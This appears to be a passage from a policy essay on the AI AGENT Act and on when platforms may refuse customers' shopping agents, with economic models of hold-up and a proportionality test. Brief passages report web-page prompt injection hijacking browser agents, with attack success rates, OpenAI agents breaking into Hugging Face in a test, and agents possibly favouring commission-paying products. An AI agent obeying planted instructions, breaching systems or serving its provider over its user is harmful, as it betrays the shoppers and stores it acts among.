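Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, gives the fullest criticism of the draft in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). She is sympathetic to its aim and compares it with older rules that opened up telephone networks. US regulators made telephone companies let customers attach their own devices to the network in the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, and later rules let customers keep their numbers when they changed companies. But Goodman doubts that anyone can yet supervise agents in the way the draft requires.

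Goodman objects in part that agents can't yet reliably explain why they acted as they did, and that when several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. This is true, but the draft requires less than she suggests. It requires records of an agent's actions, not its reasons, and ordinary software can log every page opened and every order placed.

An agent's reasons would matter if someone accused it of disloyalty. Goodman notes that shoppers want several things, such as a low price, good quality and a clear conscience, and that an agent may have to guess how to balance them. If it buys the cartridge that pays its provider a commission, it may have been disloyal or may only have guessed wrong, and a single order won't show which. A regulator could send the same request from a thousand test accounts, with and without a commission on offer, and compare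 the results. That would catch a consistent bias without requiring the agent to explain itself, but it would do little for a single customer with a complaint.

Goodman also worries about the regulator's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC more exposed to politics. She singles out registration as a provision that may depend too much on the FTC's independence. If the FTC could remove a provider from the register, it could shut that provider's agents out of every large platform's interfaces at once. The appeals process has the same weakness, since a platform on good terms with the government might expect a more favorable hearing than a provider that isn't.

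Goodman describes the bill as limited to commerce, which helps it avoid the most serious free-speech objections, but the bill goes a little further than that. The right also covers users' posts, and the draft's definition of user data includes their connections on social media. A social network that wanted to fight the law would probably start with those provisions.

Security is a more practical objection. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways into a platform. Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he cited the incident. The incident shows what capable agents can do, but those agents were taking part in a test and weren't acting for customers. An ordinary store is more likely to be harmed by a loyal agent that a dishonest seller has tricked, which registration alone can't prevent.

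As of early December 2026, the AI AGENT Act doesn't appear to have moved beyond the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Warner's earlier bill on opening up platforms, the U.S. Senate's *Augmenting Compatibility and Competition by Enabling Service Switching Act of 2025* (2025), went to the same committee with two co-sponsors, Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Warner could reintroduce the AI AGENT Act in the next Congress, but he would do better with a Republican co-sponsor.

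### Narrower openings in the EU and the UK

European lawmakers have moved towards particular kinds of access but have not created a general right to send an agent. Goodman compares Warner's bill with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with theirs, and notes that the EU has struggled to enforce that duty against Meta and Apple. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its assistant Gemini uses. That could help a rival agent operate a phone, but a shop whose app runs on the phone could still refuse to serve the agent.

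In November 2025, the Commission also proposed a system similar to California's opt-out signal. People could set their cookie choices once in their browser, and most websites would have to respect them. The European version would let software accept cookies as well as refuse them. Acceptance needs more care, because a browser maker with an advertising business would have an interest in how the setting was worded.

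The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers extend the open-banking model to other industries by regulation, without another statute. They can require companies to share a customer's data with an authorized third party and can let that third party act for the customer. A household's agent might then, for example, compare energy tariffs each month and switch supplier when it found a cheaper one. Ministers would first have to write the regulations, and the household would need a provider authorized under them.

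## When a platform may refuse an agent

Most online stores can refuse a customer's agent by blocking it or banning it in their terms. The AI AGENT Act would take part of that power away from the largest stores. Whether it should do so depends more on how stores and agents would behave than on what current statutes mean. Stores that are free to refuse any agent can shut out good ones to protect their own business, but if they had to admit every agent, they couldn't protect themselves or their customers from bad ones.

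Zhang and Xu compare three regimes:

- Under platform control, the store may block any agent for any reason.
- Under user control, the shopper may send whatever agent she likes, as long as it does only what she could do herself.
- Under certified delegation, the store must admit an agent that meets a published standard and may refuse any other.

Amazon's terms are a clear example of platform control, and Senator Warner's bill comes close to certified delegation. Pattison and colleagues propose a presumption against blocking, which falls between user control and certified delegation. Under their proposal, an agent that identified itself would get access without first passing a test, but the platform could block it by producing evidence of a risk.

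### Why a veto can discourage investment

Zhang and Xu's argument builds on the hold-up problem, an older idea in economics about companies that depend on each other. A parts maker that buys machinery useful to only one carmaker is in a weak position if the carmaker later demands a lower price. If the parts maker expects this, it may not buy the machinery, and both companies lose.

In the model, the shopper, the provider and the store each invest before they know what terms they will get. The shopper works out what she wants the agent to do and how to check on it. The provider adapts the agent to the store and adds safeguards such as activity logs. The store pays for servers, login systems and fraud prevention. Each investment makes the others more productive, since a good agent is worth little if the store's checkout keeps failing.

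The three then bargain over the value they can create together. The model splits it using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Each party gets the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the three could join the deal. A party that the others can easily do without therefore gets less.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the three can create $60 of value together. The shopper and the store could create $24 without the agent, because she can shop by hand. The provider and the store could create $12 without any effort from her, for instance by building an assistant into the store's website. If the store can block the agent, the shopper and the provider can create nothing without the store's cooperation. If she has a right to use the agent anyway, say they can create $18. The formula then gives these shares:

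| | Store may block the agent | Shopper has a right to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper | $20 | $23 |
| Provider | $14 | $17 |
| Store | $26 | $20 |

The total is the same in both columns, so at this stage the right only moves $6 from the store to the other two. But the right can affect the total earlier, when the provider decides how much to invest. Suppose an improvement to the agent would add $6 to what all three can create, add $3 to what the shopper and provider could create without the store's cooperation, and change nothing else. The provider's share would rise by $2 if the store has a veto and by $2.50 if the shopper has a right. If the improvement costs the provider $2.25, the provider gains from making it only when the shopper has a right, although it adds $6 to the total either way.

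Under an unlimited user right, the provider spends too little on safety because it gets only a third of the benefit when its agent causes less harm. If a safeguard costs $2 and prevents $3 of fraud, the provider receives only $1 of that benefit, so it won't pay for the safeguard. The provider has the same incentive under platform control, but there the store can keep the unsafe agent out.

Certification is meant to deal with both problems. The provider has to invest enough to bring the expected harm below a set limit, and in return the store loses its veto. Zhang and Xu ran the model with one set of assumed values and compared each regime with the best possible outcome:

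| Regime | Provider's investment | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.89 | None |
| Platform control | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.5% |

These figures are illustrative values chosen to show how the mechanism works, not estimates based on Amazon or any other company.

### How far to trust the model

Certification looks much better than either alternative in the table, but much of its advantage comes from a simplification. The model uses a single number for the provider's investment in both shopping ability and safety, so a safety standard that makes the provider spend more also makes the agent better at shopping. In reality, a company can spend heavily on logs and audits without making its agent any better at finding ink. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their simulations can't separate the two effects. Lower risk accounts directly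 for only about 2 percent of the gain from replacing platform control with certification.

The standard also has to be about right, because certification beat both alternatives over only about 17 percent of the range of standards tested. At the best standard, the provider would have to invest more than is in its own interest, so it might need a subsidy.

The hold-up result is more robust, since the provider invested less under platform control than under user control in all 14 variations of the model. But the model assumes that the investment is specific to one platform, whereas a modern agent can read almost any web page. If Amazon blocks an agent, the provider loses Amazon's customers but can use nearly all the same software at Walmart. Perplexity and Meta released shopping agents knowing that Amazon might block them. Hold-up is probably a bigger worry for a small company whose product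 works with only one platform, such as a tool for managing a WeChat account.

The model also doesn't determine who should do the certifying. Zhang and Xu point out that a platform knows its own weaknesses best but could use safety rules to raise a rival's costs, while a government agency might update its standards too slowly. They find independent auditors under public oversight more attractive when the platform competes with the agents. That seems right, although auditors paid by providers would have a reason to be lenient.

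### A test for refusals

Pattison and colleagues would judge each refusal by its reasons. They borrow a proportionality test that courts in many countries use for government restrictions on people's rights. A restriction on agents has to meet three conditions:

1. It is suited to its aim.
2. It is necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs don't outweigh its benefits.

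The platform also needs evidence that the kind of agent it is restricting poses a concrete risk. That evidence can come from an accident or from safety tests that reveal a plausible way for harm to happen, but not from speculation about what agents might do.

The second condition is harder to meet than the first. Nearly any ban serves some legitimate aim, but a store that could have used a spending cap will struggle to show that it needed a ban.

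### Security and fraud

Platforms that refuse agents cite security most prominently. Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the court's ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The appeals judges had found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited, but it is well documented that hidden instructions on a web page can hijack an agent.

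In August 2025 Anthropic reported that malicious instructions succeeded in 23.6 percent of test attacks on its browser agent before it added new safeguards, and in 11.2 percent afterwards. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1 percent with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. These were deliberate attacks, so the figures don't measure how often an agent follows malicious instructions during ordinary shopping. They also come from the company that sells the agent. But even a 1 percent rate matters if a criminal can place the same malicious instructions in front of a million agents.

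A ban addresses this danger by keeping agents out of accounts, but whether it is necessary depends on what an agent could do inside. A store can limit the damage by allowing delivery only to an address already on file, for example. A bank has a stronger case for refusing to let an agent make transfers on its own, because a single transfer to a thief may be impossible to recover.

The requirement that a platform have evidence about the particular kind of agent is harder to apply. A flaw in Comet doesn't show that Muse is unsafe, but Amazon can't test every new agent before it arrives. Amazon could reasonably refuse agents whose providers won't publish any safety tests, which would be milder than refusing all agents.

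Fraud is in one respect a better reason to refuse an agent than the risk of hijacking, because more of the harm falls on people who didn't choose the agent. When a thief buys something online with a stolen card, the store usually bears the loss. The risk of fraud justifies refusing agents that don't identify themselves, since the store has no milder way to tell them from a thief's bot. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an agent that signs its requests and sends the order to the shopper's usual address.

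### Server load and other people's privacy

Heavy traffic rarely justifies a ban, because a cap on requests protects the servers just as well. A separate interface built for programs can also help. It can send a price without the pictures and menus around it, which is easier for both the store and the agent. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that Walmart considers its ordinary website slow and error-prone for agents.

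Privacy matters much more when an agent uses a messaging service than when it buys ink within one shopper's account. Zhang and Xu contrast Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and WeChat's dispute over the Doubao phone, where the agent could read messages from people who had never agreed to it. A milder rule might let an agent draft replies but not store the conversation, but WeChat couldn't enforce it alone because it can't see what the agent's provider keeps. A messaging service therefore has a better case than a store for refusing agents until someone independent can check what their providers keep.

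### Advertising

One of Amazon's two complaints about advertising is that agents distort the count of how many people see an advertisement. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's argument that it has to filter out AI-generated views before it charges advertisers. Advertisers shouldn't pay for views by software, but a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would be enough to address this complaint, because Amazon could then leave their views out of the count.

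The other complaint is that a shopper who sends an agent doesn't see the advertisements. Pattison and colleagues doubt that this can justify a ban. They compare agents to ad blockers, which people may lawfully use to remove advertisements from the pages they visit. But many news sites refuse to show a reader an article until she turns off her ad blocker, and the law generally lets them. The fact that ad blockers are lawful therefore doesn't show that a site has to serve the people who use them.

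The third condition of the test is more useful here, because the balance differs between businesses. Amazon makes money when the shopper buys ink, whether or not she sees an advertisement. A free newspaper may make nothing from a reader whose agent skips the advertisements, and if enough readers do this, it will have to charge or close. Pattison and colleagues accept that platforms may restrict agents to cover their costs if advertising income falls faster than alternatives can replace it. They hope agents will make small payments for articles practical, because an agent could judge whether an article is worth five cents without asking its user. Amazon has a rather poor reason to turn agents away, but a free newspaper has a fairly good one until such a payment system is common.

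### The shopping experience

A shopper who is unhappy with her agent can stop using it, even if Amazon is right that agents give its customers a worse experience. A notice that Amazon might have cheaper ink would inform her and leave the choice to her. Amazon has a better argument about returns, since it pays to handle the parcel when an agent orders the wrong cartridge. But it could charge for unusually frequent returns, whoever placed the orders.

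### Protecting a rival product

Pattison and colleagues don't accept protecting the platform's own agent as a legitimate aim, so a ban that exists for that purpose fails before the test is applied. That purpose is hard to prove. According to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals. Amazon answered that Perplexity had broken the law, which could be true even if Perplexity is right about the ban's purpose.

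Amazon competes in this market. It has offered its shopping-assistant technology to other retailers, starting with the fashion brand Kate Spade (Walk-Morris, 2026, *Amazon offers AI agent tech to other retailers*). It also has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, which it began testing in 2025. The agent shows customers products that Amazon doesn't sell and completes the purchase on the other retailer's site.

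Wu contrasts Amazon's lawsuit with Buy for Me and cites a January 2026 Modern Retail report that brands were upset to find their products there without their permission. Amazon lets brands opt out, so it can claim to follow the rule it applies to others, that an agent should leave when a business tells it to. But that defence doesn't fit Amazon's complaint that Meta hadn't obtained permission for Muse, because Amazon hadn't obtained permission from the upset brands either.

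Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but a regulator can check whether Amazon would admit its own agent under conditions that it refuses to offer Meta, and whether it refuses an agent that meets every safety rule it has published. If either is true, competition is the more likely explanation.

US competition law wouldn't help Perplexity much. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that companies generally have no duty to assist their rivals. An important exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint lift ticket with its smaller competitor. Amazon never had such an arrangement with Perplexity.

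Pattison and colleagues see more promise in cases about products redesigned to exclude rivals. In *C.R. Bard v. M3 Systems* (1998), a maker of biopsy guns had changed its gun so that other companies' needles no longer fit. One test in such cases is whether the change would make economic sense if it didn't exclude a rival. Amazon could probably pass that test, because keeping shoppers in front of its advertisements is profitable even if no rival agent is harmed. A competition argument may therefore need new legislation, which Pattison and colleagues want. In the meantime, they suggest that the FTC treat secret blocking as deceptive if it would affect a customer's choice of service.

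### The platforms' best case

Platforms can argue that they don't need a reason to refuse an agent, which makes their position stronger than a list of individual reasons suggests. Amazon, for example, built its store and pays for it. A high-street shop may turn away a personal shopper without proving that she is dangerous, and it is not obvious why an online shop should have to meet a test that courts designed for governments.

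Pattison and colleagues reply that sites already have to accept screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use them. They add that platforms often describe themselves as neutral marketplaces to avoid responsibility for what their users do, and that a neutral marketplace shouldn't dictate how people enter it. The second reply is weak against Amazon, which sells many of the goods itself, but stronger against a social network.

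Zhang and Xu's more modest answer is that a right to delegate wouldn't give the shopper any control over Amazon's servers or code, or oblige Amazon to build anything new. It would only limit Amazon's power to make her operate her account by hand. That is still a real restriction on an owner, and it is easier to justify for a store that millions of people can't easily avoid than for a small shop with many competitors. The size threshold in Warner's bill reflects this difference.

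Amazon can also argue that customers hold it responsible when something goes wrong. If an agent buys the wrong ink, the shopper will probably complain to Amazon first. The appeals judges expected her to blame the agent she had chosen, but she may not know whether the agent or Amazon made the mistake. Clear records would help, as would a rule making an agent's provider pay for the agent's errors. Without such a rule, a store has some reason to prefer agents whose providers have agreed to pay.

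A platform can also invoke its freedom to choose its business partners. The agent's provider can reply that it is only acting for an existing customer, which is convincing as long as the agent uses the same pages as the customer. The reply is weaker if the provider wants a special interface, technical support or a share of the sale, since business partners normally negotiate these.

EFF (2026) and its allies argued in their brief supporting Perplexity that letting website owners police the tools people use to access their sites would undermine competition. Wu adds that a veto "cannot survive" once every large platform both receives agents and sends out its own. I expect the veto to survive, because large companies can trade access with one another, while a new provider has nothing to offer in return.

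### Negotiated access

Some stores have started to admit agents on published terms. In October 2026, Walmart announced a gateway for agents, profiles that let customers control them, and rules for the agents (*Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). According to *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026), an agent "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", may not change the shopper's payment method, and may see only the information it needs. Walmart will block agents that break these rules.

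The customer approves every purchase unless she chooses to give the agent a budget. She can review its orders separately from her own and switch the agent off at any time. Walmart will also help an agent find the things she usually buys without showing it her whole shopping history. For the ink order, the agent could find out which cartridge she needs without seeing what else she has bought.

These milder measures make a complete ban hard to defend as necessary. Walmart sells many of the same things as Amazon and faces many of the same risks, so Amazon would have to explain why similar limits wouldn't work in its own store. However, Walmart's gateway was still a trial version in October, and its record on fraud and mistaken orders will be a better test of these limits than Walmart's announcement.

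Other companies are building similar routes. Wu lists Shopify's Agentic Storefronts, which let agents find products and pay for them through Shopify's own systems, and a standard from OpenAI and Stripe under which the merchant remains the seller. *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon itself announced a plugin on September 23, 2026, three days after it began blocking Muse, that lets the independent merchants on its site run their Amazon businesses from Anthropic's Claude. Amazon evidently lets another company's AI work with its users' accounts when Amazon has chosen the company and built the connection.

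Negotiated access solves most of the practical problems for a shopper whose agent the store has approved. But PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) observes that the retailer still decides whether the agent gets in. In Zhang and Xu's terms, Walmart's system resembles certification, but Walmart writes the standard, judges who meets it and can change it later. A large provider can bargain over such changes, because Walmart would lose sales if the provider's agent stopped shopping there. Someone who runs OpenClaw on her own laptop has no such influence, and if Walmart turns her agent away, she will have to buy the ink herself or shop somewhere else.
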